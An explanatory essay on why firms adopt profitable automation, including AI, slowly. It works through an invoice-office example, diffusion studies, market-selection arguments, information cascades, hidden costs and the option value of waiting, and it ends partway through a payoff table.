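# Computer automation as a profit signal, and why firms are slow to follow it

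## Automation that looks profitable but spreads slowly

Automation means having a machine or program do a task that a person did before. Examples range from the spinning and threshing machines of the Industrial Revolution to industrial robots, payroll software and artificial intelligence (AI). Firms usually automate to cut costs, and the estimated savings are often large. Yet many firms adopt a new technology years after the first ones do, and some never adopt it. Economists disagree about why. Some think the slow firms are making a mistake that competition will eventually correct. Others think the estimates leave out costs that are visible to managers but not to outsiders.

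Labour-replacing computing is automation that uses computers, software, computer-controlled machines or AI. A program that receives and dispatches sales orders without a clerk counts, but a spreadsheet that makes the clerk quicker does not. The same software may or may not count, depending on how a firm uses it. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) studied a US Census Bureau survey of more than 300,000 firms, covering 2016 to 2018, that asked why firms had bought their technology. Weighted by number of employees, 55% of firms using AI and 65% of those using robots wanted to automate tasks that workers had done. Among users of specialised software (programs dedicated to one business function), the share was 30–35%.

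### An invoice office

Suppose an office employs 20 clerks to process invoices at $50,000 a year each, for a total wage bill of $1 million. A supplier offers software that can do the work of eight of them. Licences cost $100,000 a year, and installation costs $300,000 once. Cutting the eight jobs would save the office $400,000 a year in wages, or $300,000 after licence fees.

The apparent return on a technology is the yearly saving divided by the visible cost, meaning purchase and installation. For the office:

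apparent return = ($400,000 − $100,000) ÷ $300,000 = 100% a year

The office recovers its money in twelve months, and few other investments pay nearly as well. The return is only "apparent" because the calculation leaves out costs missing from the supplier's quote, such as retraining the remaining clerks.

Economists usually put the decision in terms of the "task model", which Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, sets out in a review of the research. To make anything, a firm has to complete a list of tasks, and it gives each task to whoever or whatever does it most cheaply. Write *w* for the wage and *a* for the amount of the task that a worker gets through in the time that wage buys. One unit of the task then costs *w/a* with a worker. If a dollar buys *q* units of equipment, and each unit of equipment gets through *b* units of the task, the same unit costs 1/(*bq*) with a machine. The firm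 automates when

*w/a* > 1/(*bq*)

For the eight clerks' work, the left side of the inequality is $400,000 a year and the right side is $100,000 plus a yearly share of the installation cost. The inequality can also hold narrowly. If the licences cost $390,000 and installation were free, the office would still automate, and eight people would lose their jobs for a saving of $10,000 a year. Restrepo and his co-author Daron Acemoglu call technologies of this kind "so-so".

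In the basic model, firms can use equipment as soon as they acquire it, with no time for installation or learning, so every firm automates as soon as the machine is cheaper. The model produces slow adoption only if economists add an adoption cost, as Restrepo notes they can.

### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Studies of automation measure its results in two ways that a reader can easily confuse. Labour productivity is output per hour of work: invoices per clerk-hour, say. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all measured inputs together, so that for the office it compares the number of invoices with clerks and software combined. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the US government's handbook on its own methods, links the two with an approximate formula:

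growth in labour productivity ≈ growth in TFP + (capital's share × growth in capital per hour worked) + (labour's share × growth in workers' skill and experience)

Labour productivity can therefore rise simply because each worker has more equipment.

Suppose the office handles 100,000 invoices a year before and after it installs the software. Labour productivity rises by two thirds, from 5,000 invoices per clerk with twenty clerks to about 8,300 with twelve. Excluding installation, the office's inputs fall from $1 million to $700,000 a year, so each dollar of inputs yields about 43% more output, which is the gain in TFP. If the licence fee were $400,000 instead, labour productivity would still rise by two thirds, but inputs would still cost $1 million and TFP would not change. A researcher who knows only the output per worker cannot tell these two cases apart. Restrepo gives the same warning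 about company data. When a firm's sales per worker rise relative to those of a competitor that pays the same wages, the firm has come to rely more on capital or skill, which does not make it more productive.

### What "adoption" can mean

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from the first firms that use it to the rest, as when cash machines spread from a few American banks in the 1970s to nearly all of them. It is hard to measure by counting adopters because researchers use "adoption" for at least three situations. A firm may own a technology, use it somewhere, or run the core of its business on it. The invoice office could buy its licences and leave the software idle, try it on one customer's invoices, or send every invoice through it. Only the last saves $300,000 a year. An office that leaves the software idle loses $100,000 a year, but a careless survey would still count it as an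 adopter.

Workplaces often own more advanced technology than they mostly use. Cirera, Comin and Cruz (2025), in *Technology Sophistication Across Establishments*, surveyed more than 21,000 workplaces in 15 countries, including South Korea and Burkina Faso. They divided the work into business functions, such as marketing or quality control, and ranked the technologies for each from simplest to most advanced. In marketing, the ranking runs from face-to-face conversations with customers to big-data analytics and AI. For each function, they recorded the most advanced technology the workplace had and the one it used most. Where a workplace used several technologies for one function, the two differed in 63% of cases. The gap was just as common in old workplaces as in young ones and did not depend on how long ago the advanced technology had arrived, so early difficulties with new technology are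 unlikely to explain it. Productivity was also more closely correlated with the technology a workplace used most than with the most advanced one it had. Well-run workplaces may simply be both more productive and better at using advanced technology, but the correlation is still a good reason not to rely only on counts of how many workplaces own a technology.

The choice of definition matters even more for AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) scored the annual reports of America's largest listed companies on a five-step scale, from no sign of adoption to AI as a core part of the business. Its scores for 2025 give an adoption rate of 82% if any sign of AI counts, including firms that were only exploring it, 21% if AI must be in production or beyond, and 11% if it must be at the core of the business. Survey wording has a similar effect. When the Census Bureau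 stopped asking American firms about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about AI in any business function, the measured rate jumped from about 10% to 17%, although few of those firms had changed anything in between (St. Louis Fed, *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, 2026). Surveys also miss some use because workers may not realise that their specialised software has AI inside it (EIG, 2026).

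### The argument from profit, and the puzzle

The argument that firms should follow the profit has three steps.

1. If an automation is profitable, a firm has reason to adopt it. The invoice office can see a return of 100% a year, and it needs no further prompting from a regulator or an economist.
2. Firms that hold back lose out to firms that do not. A rival with the software can charge less per invoice, so customers drift away from the office with 20 clerks until it automates, shrinks or closes. Economists call this process market selection.
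3. Wide adoption is therefore efficient. The economy gets the same invoices from fewer resources, and the eight clerks can do something else that people want.

The first step fails if the apparent return isn't close to the real one. The second fails if customers can't switch or no rivals have automated yet. The third fails if the costs and savings the firm counts differ from those that fall on everybody, including the eight clerks.

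Profitable automation has mostly spread slowly, though it would spread fast if all three steps held without friction. Atkin et al. (2014) cite Arnulf Grübler's count of 265 technologies that spread through the United States, most of which took 15 to 30 years to do so. The number of users typically follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, describe two simple ways to get such a curve. Firms may differ in how much they gain, so that those with the most to gain buy first and the others follow as the price falls. Or firms may gain equally but hear about the technology at different times, each learning from its neighbours. Hall and Khan also observe that a firm that has not adopted a technology has not refused it for good, because it can decide again each year whether to adopt now or later.

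Some firms that hold back appear to have much to gain. Hall and Khan cite Susan Helper's 1995 study of American car-parts makers, which found that firms that stood to become significantly more efficient with computer-controlled machine tools, but had no stable customers, bought them in fewer than half of cases. Gimlin and Rule, in *Computing and Social Change*, cite Frank Lichtenberg's 1993 finding, from a survey of more than 220 large companies, that computers earned "substantial 'excess returns'", meaning more than was needed to justify their cost. By the logic of the first step, these companies should have kept buying computers until the excess was gone.

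Some firms lose nothing by not automating, because they have no use for the technology. Half of the firms in a survey studied by Acemoglu and colleagues used none of five advanced technologies, which ranged from specialised software and cloud computing to AI and robots. The main reasons firms gave were that the technology did not apply to their business and that it cost too much to deploy and integrate. The puzzle is why some firms don't adopt technology that looks profitable, and why others adopt it but gain little. The second group seems to be large at present. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (NBER, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries in which 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of the executives reported no effect on labour productivity.

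When an apparent return stays high for years, managers may be passing up profit because of ignorance, habit or weak competition. Or the return may be lower than it looks because whoever calculated it missed costs that managers take into account. The invoice office has reason to automate in the first case and to wait in the second, but an apparent return of 100% is consistent with both.

### The kinds of evidence

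Researchers have come at the question from six directions, and each suits a different part of it.

Tests on single tasks can establish whether a technology does the work faster, better or more cheaply than a person. In a much-cited study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-service agents with an AI assistant resolved more issues per hour. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) notes that this result is informative because the researchers measured something very close to the task that changed. For the same reason, the paper cautions, it doesn't show whether the tool would help a scientist who is waiting for money to run an experiment. For the invoice office, a test of this kind could confirm that the software does the work of eight clerks, but it wouldn't show whether the office ends up richer.

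Histories of particular companies and industries can show the order of events over decades, including when the machines became available, what firms had to rebuild around them, and which obstacle was overcome last. But companies with good archives may be unusual. National statistics can show whether the gains are big enough to show up in the output of a whole economy. They became famous in this field for the productivity paradox, in which heavy spending on computers came with little visible gain. Because they add all firms together, they are of little help in working out which firms gained, or why.

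Company accounts make it possible to compare sales, profits and staff before and after a firm adopts. Their great weakness is self-selection, because firms that choose to automate tend to differ beforehand from firms that do not, often by being larger or better run. A plain comparison therefore attributes to the software advantages the firm already had. Yu and colleagues describe a relation between AI adoption and profits but make no claim about cause. Surveys are the best source on how many firms use a technology and on the reasons managers give for holding back, provided the question is clear about what counts as use, though managers may not know their own reasons.

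Experiments on firms deal with self-selection by offering a technology, information or training to randomly chosen firms and comparing them with firms that did not get the offer. Atkin et al. invented a technology that they argue clearly makes football production more efficient, and gave it to some manufacturers in Pakistan to see which ones adopted it. This is the strongest way to find out what makes firms adopt. It is also expensive, so the experiments tend to cover a single trade in a single place, and a football maker in Pakistan may hesitate for reasons that don't apply to an office that processes invoices.

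## Why competition should spread profitable automation

In the early 1950s, the American economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition would push an industry towards whatever is profitable, even if nobody in it could calculate a return. Much of the argument's appeal is that it does not rely on such calculations, since managers and outsiders often disagree about what an automation will earn.

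### Survival without foresight

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) begins with a problem in the usual advice to maximise profit. A firm can only choose an action with a range of possible profits, and the ranges for different actions overlap. The invoice office's software might save $300,000 a year, or it might fail and waste the licence fee, while keeping all 20 clerks has a narrower range of results. The goal of maximising profit doesn't determine which range the office should prefer.

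Alchian proposed looking at firms' results instead of their motives. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. He asked readers to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be once travellers on the other roads run out of petrol. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic will be there instead, even though no traveller has changed course.

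He applied the same reasoning to labour. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman tells a researcher that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have lower costs and a better chance of surviving. After some firms close, the average firm uses fewer workers per machine, although no firm has changed its methods. An industry could therefore automate without any manager deciding to, and a survey of managers would not detect it.

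Friedman made the bolder claim in 1953 that firms behave as if they maximised their expected returns, much as an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had solved the equations of motion. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, quote his reason. A firm whose habits or hunches happen to match the profitable choice "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand", while other firms lose resources and can keep going only with outside money.

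Alchian made the weaker claim that a firm needs positive profits to survive, not the largest possible profits, and that it earns them by doing better than its actual competitors. He compared business to a race in which somebody wins even if all the runners loaf. Competition does not threaten the office with 20 clerks while its rivals also have 20 clerks. Competition can only select among methods that some firm has tried, so the argument depends on a first adopter and does little to explain why any firm would automate first.

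Alchian also argued that firms unable to work out the best action copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. He explained customary price mark-ups and "proper" advertising budgets this way. Some firms copy badly and improve on the original by accident, and others then copy the improvement. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

Alchian acknowledged weaknesses in this process. The success that firms copy may be luck. In an example he borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and an observer might think they were skilled. Trial and error also does not reliably lead to the best method. Alchian compared the firm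 to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. A firm that would lose money for two years while it reorganised around new software is in a similar position, because each small step towards the change looks like a mistake.

### Corn, coal and locomotives

Neither economist measured how quickly profitable methods spread. Zvi Griliches did in 1957 for hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that American farmers took up from the 1930s. He plotted the share of each state's corn land planted with hybrid seed over time. The S-shaped curves were so regular that he could summarise each of 31 states with three numbers: the year the seed reached a tenth of its eventual share, how fast it then spread, and the eventual share itself.

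Profit largely explained all three. The seed spread faster and further where farmers gained more from switching. Starting dates depended on the seed companies, which had to breed varieties for each region's soil, climate and pests and served the most promising markets first. Farmers in Alabama began years after farmers in Iowa in large part because nobody had yet sold them a suitable seed.

Rural sociologists objected because their interviews in Iowa had found various reasons for adopting, including advice from neighbours and how well the seed fitted a farm's existing practices. Griliches replied that these things affected profit, or farmers' view of it, so contrasting them with profit was a "false dichotomy". David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, points out that this reply conceded a lot, because hybrid corn needed fertiliser, more water and more weeding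 to give its full yield, and a farmer who switched needed credit in case the harvest failed. A farmer who knew all about the seed could therefore sensibly turn it down. If "profitability" covers all of that, the claim that profit governs adoption is safe. But comparing only the price and yield of the seed cannot test that claim, and apparent returns have the same defect.

Edwin Mansfield took the method into industry. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, tracked how twelve innovations spread among firms in four industries: coal, steel, brewing and railroads. The innovations included the continuous mining machine and the continuous wide strip mill for steel. He supposed that the proportion of remaining firms that adopt in a given year rises with the profitability of the innovation and with the share of firms already using it, and falls with the size of the outlay.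 With some simplification, that gives the logistic curve:

share adopted = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here *t* is time in years, *a* fixes the starting point and *b* sets the speed. Holdouts adopt at a yearly rate of *b* times the share of the industry that has already adopted. If *b* is 0.3 a year, that rate is 3% a year when a tenth of the industry has the machine and 15% a year when half of it does. The curve is S-shaped because this rate rises while the number of holdouts shrinks. Adoption grows from a tenth of the industry to half in ln 9 ÷ *b* years, or a little over seven years when *b* is 0.3.

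Mansfield then estimated *b* for each innovation. As he had predicted, it was higher for more profitable innovations and lower for those that needed a larger outlay. According to Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, profitability and outlay accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in how fast innovations spread, and adding the durability of the old equipment or the state of the business cycle did not improve the explanation. On average, it took five to ten years for half the firms in an industry to start using an innovation, though this varied widely.

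Even after firms began using a new machine, replacing the old ones could take years. Mansfield found that more than 70% of 30 railroads took over eight years to replace their steam locomotives with diesels, and a tenth took more than fourteen. He later reported in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, a survey of the field, that it generally took more than ten years for all the major firms in his four industries to start using a new technique.

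These results support the argument from profit up to a point, since more profitable techniques did spread faster. But a good fit across twelve innovations is modest evidence when each curve rests on about ten observations and the smaller firms are left out. The S-shape is also weak evidence about the cause. Mansfield assumed that news spreads among firms like an infection, which is one of the two explanations that Hall and Khan describe. In the other, adopters differ in how much they gain. David's study of the mechanical reaper, a labour-saving harvesting machine that spread through the American Midwest before the Civil War, fits this second explanation. Farmers with the most grain bought reapers first because they could spread the fixed cost over more acres. Others followed as the machine became cheaper relative to wages and its design improved. In David's account, both early and late buyers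 calculated correctly.

Railroads are a harder case for that kind of explanation. *Competitive Diffusion* attributes the slow spread of diesel locomotives to information barriers, which firms must spend money to overcome. If that is right, the railroads that switched late missed a profit, but they would have had to spend money to get it.

### How fast selection works

Mansfield counted the firms that had adopted a technology, and that count rises mainly when another firm adopts. Market selection can spread automation even if no other firm adopts it, because an efficient adopter may grow while other firms shrink. A small calculation gives an idea of how long that takes.

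Take ten firms of equal size that sell the same thing at a price that just covers their costs. One of them automates and saves $8 a year on every $100 of capacity. It puts the whole saving into more capacity, so it grows about 8% a year relative to the rest. The other nine never copy it. The adopter's share of the market, divided by the combined share of its rivals, starts at 1/9 and rises by 8% a year:

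share ÷ (1 − share) = (1/9) × 1.08^t

The adopter reaches half the market when 1.08^t equals 9, which takes ln 9 ÷ ln 1.08, or about 29 years. After ten years it has 19%. David shows that reinvestment of this kind also produces a logistic curve, so the same formula can describe both processes. Here *b* is ln 1.08, or 0.077, about a quarter of the value in the earlier example.

In Mansfield's industries, it took five to ten years for half the firms to adopt. In that time, the automated firm in the example would have grown from 10% of the market to between 14% and 19%. For selection alone to reach half the market that quickly, the adopter would have to outgrow its rivals by 25% to 55% a year. Some firms manage that for a while, but they need customers who will switch quickly and staff who can run a business that doubles in size every two or three years. The example also overstates the effect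 of selection, because owners usually take out some of the profit, and threatened rivals cut their prices or accept lower margins to keep their customers.

| Adopter's yearly gain on rivals | Years to half the market, one adopter in ten | Years to half the market, three adopters in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 56 | 22 |
| 8% | 29 | 11 |
| 20% | 12 | 5 |

The last column gives the same calculation when two rivals copy the first firm at the outset. Their copying saves more time than raising the cost advantage from 8% to 15% would. Imitation must therefore account for most of the adoption wherever a technology spreads within a decade, and selection matters mainly as a threat that makes firms imitate. Experiments on firms can test how seriously managers take that threat. Comparisons between industries provide some evidence that rivalry matters. Anthony Romeo found that computer-controlled machine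 tools spread faster in American industries that had more firms and smaller differences in size between them, though his sample of industries was small.

Imitation also takes money and time. Mansfield and his colleagues asked firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries what it cost to imitate 48 new products. On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. For one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation, often because the innovator had know-how that no patent disclosed. An office that buys its software from a supplier avoids most of the development cost. But if its rival gained an advantage by reorganising work around the software, the office still has to work out how to do that for itself.

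### Whether the survivors are the efficient firms

Sidney Winter made the selection argument explicit in financial terms. A firm that earns more can keep more money to invest and grow faster, so the most profitable decision rules should come to dominate an industry. But in later work with Richard Nelson, he noted that the relative profitability of these rules may change when the market does.

The invoice office in the earlier example pays $390,000 a year for licences, only $10,000 less than its eight clerks would cost. If wages fall by 3%, the clerks would cost $388,000, and a firm whose rule is to keep its clerks would do better than one whose rule is to automate. Automation might itself cause that fall, if enough offices adopt the software and enough clerks are looking for work. A firm that became a market leader because its rule suited the old prices may then have the wrong rule, and the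 firms whose rule would now be best may have closed.

In Blume and Easley's mathematical model of this argument, each firm has one owner, who cannot borrow and must pay for next year's inputs out of this year's revenue. They prove that if two owners are equally patient, and one maximises profit and consistently earns a higher return, the other's share of the industry's funds shrinks towards zero. This supports Alchian and Friedman's argument, but it depends on the owners being equally patient. Survival depends on the return multiplied by the weight the owner gives to next year's spending compared with this year's. For an owner who earns 10% and weighs next year at 0.90, the result is 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99. For an owner who earns only 5% but weighs next year at 0.95, it is 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so in the long run this owner drives the more profitable firm out. An office that automates and pays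 the savings to its owners may therefore never grow at its rivals' expense.

Selecting the right firms is not enough to make the economy efficient, either. As successful firms grow, they produce more, which changes prices and the relative profitability of different firms. Blume and Easley show that if this process settles down, the outcome is efficient in the economist's sense that nobody could gain without someone else losing. But when prices respond strongly to output, the model can cycle forever, with too much money in one kind of firm and then in another. In one of their examples, the economy produces less than it could from the same inputs. This analysis also leaves out costs that fall outside the firm, such as those borne by the displaced clerks.

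Opening a capital market, so that investors can move money to the best firms, solves the problem if all investors have correct expectations, but then nobody funds a badly run firm and there is nothing left to select. Blume and Easley give examples in which investors disagree and those with wrong beliefs survive, and even grow richer, while they go on funding firms that do not maximise profit. Friedman had allowed that outside money could keep a poor firm alive, and these examples show that it can do so indefinitely. Such a firm may have refused to automate, or may have automated at a loss and found backers who believe in it, so its survival is weak evidence that its choice was profitable.

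### What a rival's adoption reveals

If imitation spreads most automation, it matters how much a firm can learn from seeing a rival adopt. Sometimes it learns very little because the rival is in an informational cascade, where a firm does best to copy earlier firms whatever its own information suggests. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple model of a cascade, which the following example applies to invoice offices.

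The software is equally likely to be profitable or unprofitable before any trials. Each office runs a private trial, which gives the right answer 70% of the time. The offices then decide in turn whether to adopt the software. Each can see what earlier offices decided, but not their trial results or whether they made money.

1. The first office follows its trial, so everyone can infer the result from its decision.
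2. The second office has its own trial and the first office's. If the two agree, it does what both suggest. If they conflict, they cancel out, and the model assumes it follows its own. Everyone can infer its result too.
3. Suppose both adopted. The third office knows of two good trials. If its own trial goes badly, that cancels one of them and leaves one good trial, so the chance that the software pays is still 70%. It adopts. It would also have adopted after a good trial.
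4. The fourth office learns nothing from the third, which would have adopted in any case. It is in the same position as the third office was and makes the same choice, as does every office after it.

Two good trials put the chance that the software pays at 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, which is a fair reason to buy. But the chance is still 84% after 20 or 200 offices have adopted it, because only the first two decisions provided any information. If 20 offices had published their trials, with 14 good and 6 bad, the chance would be 99.9%.

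So the industry ends up making the wrong choice in about 16% of cases, and it can err in either direction. If the first two trials give the wrong result and both offices refuse, every later office refuses software that would have been profitable, including offices whose own trials went well. Cascades can thus account for slow adoption as well as for fashion. With trials this reliable, the first two agree 58% of the time, and when they do, a cascade begins with the third office.

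Cascades form on little evidence, so they also break easily. Suppose a trade magazine reports a failed trial that is as reliable as any office's own. An office whose own trial also failed now has two bad results against two good ones, so it follows its own result and refuses. The next office can learn from that decision, and information starts to accumulate again.

The model makes the harsh assumption that offices never find out how earlier adopters fared. Alchian's firms copied success, which is a much better guide than a purchase, but in practice rivals see the purchase first. A supplier will announce a new customer within weeks, while the savings may take years to show up in the accounts and may never appear separately. Until then, an office learns more from hearing that a competitor has renewed its software licence than from hearing that it bought the software.

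## Why a firm may be right to wait

An office that can learn little from its rivals' purchases has to work out for itself what the software would earn. It starts from a supplier's quote, which leaves a lot out. Once managers allow for what is missing, waiting may be more profitable than buying.

### Outlays missing from the quote

The invoice office's apparent return of 100% rests on an installation cost of $300,000. Suppose the office must also spend $900,000 on redesigning its work and training its staff. Someone has to write down the approval rules that the clerks carry in their heads, clean up years of supplier records, and teach the twelve remaining clerks to deal with invoices that the software rejects. Meanwhile payments go out late, and penalties and temporary staff cost another $300,000. The yearly saving is still $300,000, so:

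return = $300,000 ÷ ($300,000 + $900,000 + $300,000) = 20% a year

The office now needs five years instead of one to recover its money. The supplier's price also matters less than it seemed to. Halving the installation charge would double the apparent return to 200%, but it would raise the full return only from 20% to about 22%.

The invoice office has four dollars of hidden cost for each visible dollar, a ratio that would be too high for some technologies. In *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, David cites a study by David Teece of 26 projects that transferred manufacturing methods in chemicals, oil refining and machinery. Exchanging know-how, adapting designs, training and debugging took 19% of the total cost on average. Computers seem to need far more of this spending. In *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) estimate that the capital that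 goes with computers, including intangible assets, may be five or more times what the statistics record. Five is also the ratio of full to visible cost in the invoice office.

Quotes can also leave out benefits. Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe an electronic ordering system that the medical supplier Baxter gave to hospitals. It cost $30 million up front and about $3 million a year to run, and saved $10–15 million a year, largely because Baxter's sales staff no longer wrote out orders by hand. After running costs, the apparent return was 23% to 40% a year. Baxter's managers believed the company gained even more from extra sales at the 5,500 hospitals that had installed the system. A manager who corrects every quote downwards will sometimes turn down a good investment.

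If the invoice office's cost of capital is 10% a year, a 20% return is still worthwhile. Hidden outlays alone therefore don't justify a delay, but they use up much of the margin that could have made up for a small scale of operation or uncertain savings.

### Offices too small to gain

An office one-fifth the size has four clerks and saves $60,000 a year. If its one-off costs are also $1.5 million, its return is 4% a year, and it would do better to pay off a loan. Its costs would be lower, because four people need less training than twenty, but writing down approval rules and connecting the software to the accounts takes about as long in either office. Even if half the one-off costs shrank in proportion to size, the small office would earn less than 7%.

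The same reasoning gives a minimum size. Write *F* for the one-off cost, *r* for the return a firm requires, and *s* for the yearly saving per clerk originally employed, which is $15,000 in the example. An office gains if it has at least

N* = *r* × *F* ÷ *s*

clerks. With *r* at 10% and *F* at $1.5 million, N* is ten. Economists call this a threshold model. David's explanation of why farmers with the most grain bought reapers first has the same form, with acres in place of clerks.

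The threshold falls as the technology gets cheaper or wages rise, so the technology spreads slowly even if firms are fully informed. Suppose the full one-off cost is $6 million when the software first appears and halves every seven years. Suppose also that half of all offices have at least ten clerks, and that fewer offices are very small or very large.

| Years since launch | One-off cost | Smallest office that gains | Share of offices that gain |
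|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6 million | 40 clerks | 5% |
| 7 | $3 million | 20 clerks | 20% |
| 14 | $1.5 million | 10 clerks | 50% |
| 21 | $750,000 | 5 clerks | 80% |
| 28 | $375,000 | 3 clerks | 95% |

The last column follows an S-shaped curve, although every office knows all the facts from the start and buys as soon as its return reaches 10%. David concludes that long lags do not prove bad management. He accepts that managers can be ill-informed or stuck in their ways, but doubts that this explains most of the delay.

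The table's weak point is its assumption that the cost falls steadily. A supplier controls only its own price, and even if it gave the installation away, the threshold in the example would drop only from ten clerks to eight. The rest of the cost has to fall for other reasons. David lists several, all of which grow stronger as more firms adopt. Trained staff change jobs and take their know-how with them, users report flaws that suppliers then fix, and networks of repairers and compatible products grow. For AI, a bigger drop in cost comes when firms can rent a general-purpose model instead of building their own. Yu and colleagues cite a 2024 study of computer vision, which found that most possible uses are unprofitable if each firm has to build its own system.

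Old equipment also delays adoption, because a firm that already owns a working machine compares only its running cost with the full cost of a new one. Suppose an old system, already paid for, handles an invoice for $5, and a new one handles it for $3 plus $3 towards the purchase. An office that has the old system should keep it, because $5 is less than $6. A new office would have to buy either system, and might well pick the new one. David cites British soda makers in the late nineteenth century, who kept using the outdated Leblanc process for years after the better Solvay process became available, largely because their old plants still covered their running costs.

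### The value of waiting for news

So far the office has known how much it would save by automating. If it is unsure of the saving and can't get back what it spends, it has another reason to wait.

Suppose an automation costs 100 and will forever save either 16 a year or 6 a year, with equal odds. The firm discounts the future at 10%, so a saving of 1 a year forever is worth 10 today. Next year it will learn which figure is right.

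If the firm invests now, it expects to save 11 a year, which is worth 110. Subtracting the cost of 100 leaves a net value of 10, so under the rule in most business textbooks, the firm should invest.

If the firm waits, it invests next year only if the saving turns out to be 16. The investment is then worth 160 − 100 = 60. There is an even chance of this, so the expected value next year is 30. Discounted to today, that is 30 ÷ 1.1, or about 27.

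Waiting is worth 17 more than investing now. Economists call this difference the option value of waiting, which is what a firm gains by learning more before it spends money it cannot recover. All of the gain comes from avoiding the bad case, in which the firm would have spent 100 on savings worth 60. Waiting gains nothing in the good case, because the firm would have invested anyway.

Robert Pindyck, who later wrote the standard textbook on the subject with Avinash Dixit, works through a similar case in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990). He imagines a factory that would be worth $300 if the firm built it now and $386 if the firm waited a year to see which way prices went. For waiting to have this advantage, the firm must be unable to undo the investment and still able to make it later. Office automation is harder to undo than most investments. A haulier can sell a lorry,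 but nobody will buy the invoice office's training courses or its redesigned approval rules, and even new computers resell for well below their purchase price.

In the example, the firm should invest immediately only if the cost is below about 68, so that it expects a return above about 16% on money that costs 10%. The gap can be wider with other figures. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), by Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel, reports simulations in which it could be best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost. The invoice office is at that threshold, because at 10% a saving of $300,000 a year for ever is worth $3 million, twice the full cost of $1.5 million.

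The office's choice also depends on which cost it uses. Suppose the software is equally likely to save $600,000 a year or fail completely.

- At the full cost of $1.5 million, investing now is worth $1.5 million and waiting a year is worth about $2.05 million. The office should wait.
- At the visible cost of $300,000, investing now is worth $2.7 million and waiting is worth about $2.6 million. The office should invest.

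An outsider who sees only the supplier's quote would therefore call the delay a mistake, even if they agreed with the managers about the risk.

Few firms make such calculations. Many instead reject any project that returns less than a fixed rate, set well above their cost of capital. *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting* (McDonald, 1997) found that, for a range of cases, a suitably chosen rule of this kind leads to decisions close to the best possible. A manager who rejects a project returning 18% because the minimum is 20% may therefore be following a sound rule, or may have set that minimum out of habit.

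The risk that a rival will move first and make the investment worthless weakens the case for waiting, but less than one might expect. In the example, the value of waiting is 27 multiplied by the probability that no rival does this, and investing now becomes the better choice only if the probability that one does exceeds 63%. In Pindyck's extreme case, the market has room for only one firm, and a firm that expects a rival to enter may have no time to wait.

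The argument for waiting fails if a year's delay brings no new information. An office can learn from others only if some of them automate first and reveal how much they saved. If every office waits for the rest, managers will know no more next year than they do now, and each firm will have delayed an investment worth 10 without gaining anything.

### A technology that keeps improving

Waiting can be more profitable even when the firm is certain about future savings and costs. Suppose the saving will be 11 a year, and the cost will fall from 100 to 80 next year. Investing next year is worth (110 − 80) ÷ 1.1, or about 27, against 10 for investing now. A fall of little more than 1 would be enough to justify waiting, because a year's delay costs the firm only a tenth of its net gain. The invoice office has more to lose from delay, because its net gain at full cost is $1.5 million. It should wait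 only if it expects the cost to fall by more than $150,000, half the supplier's installation charge.

Policies that speed innovation can therefore slow adoption, as David observes, because buyers expect today's machine to be out of date soon. Smith and Ulu (2012), in *Technology Adoption with Uncertain Future Costs and Quality*, describe models in which a firm can buy only once, so it holds out for more than the usual rule requires. They consider it more realistic to let the firm buy now and upgrade later. The firm's reason to wait then depends on the cost of upgrading.

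Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, applies this to AI. A firm can deploy a system fully, run a pilot or wait. If it deploys now, its system captures only a fraction ρ of the next year's progress, because the firm has built its data links and controls around a particular model. Faster progress makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying when

(skill now) × (chance that adopting next year will pay) > ρ × (skill after a year of real use)

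Suppose a firm's skill with AI is 1 and would be 1.2 after a year of real use. If there is a 90% chance that adopting next year will be profitable, the condition holds when ρ is below 0.75. Rapid progress should not deter a firm that can swap one model for another with little rework. A pilot earns nothing directly, but it builds some skill without committing the firm. In the model, a pilot is better than waiting whenever that skill is worth more than the pilot costs.

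Tewari is an investor, and the paper contains theory and simulated numbers instead of data on firms. It cites one piece of evidence, a finding by Gandhi and colleagues that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut their investment after the public launch of a widely used AI assistant in late 2022. That is consistent with the option to wait, but technology firms, which are among the most exposed, were also cutting back at the time for other reasons.

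### Changes that pay only together

Whether a pilot teaches anything depends on what the firm changes during it. Suppose the invoice office can install the software, reorganise its work, do both or do neither, with these yearly results compared with doing nothing:

| | Keep the old organisation | Reorganise |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all the clerks | 0 | −3 |
| Install the software | −5 | +12 |

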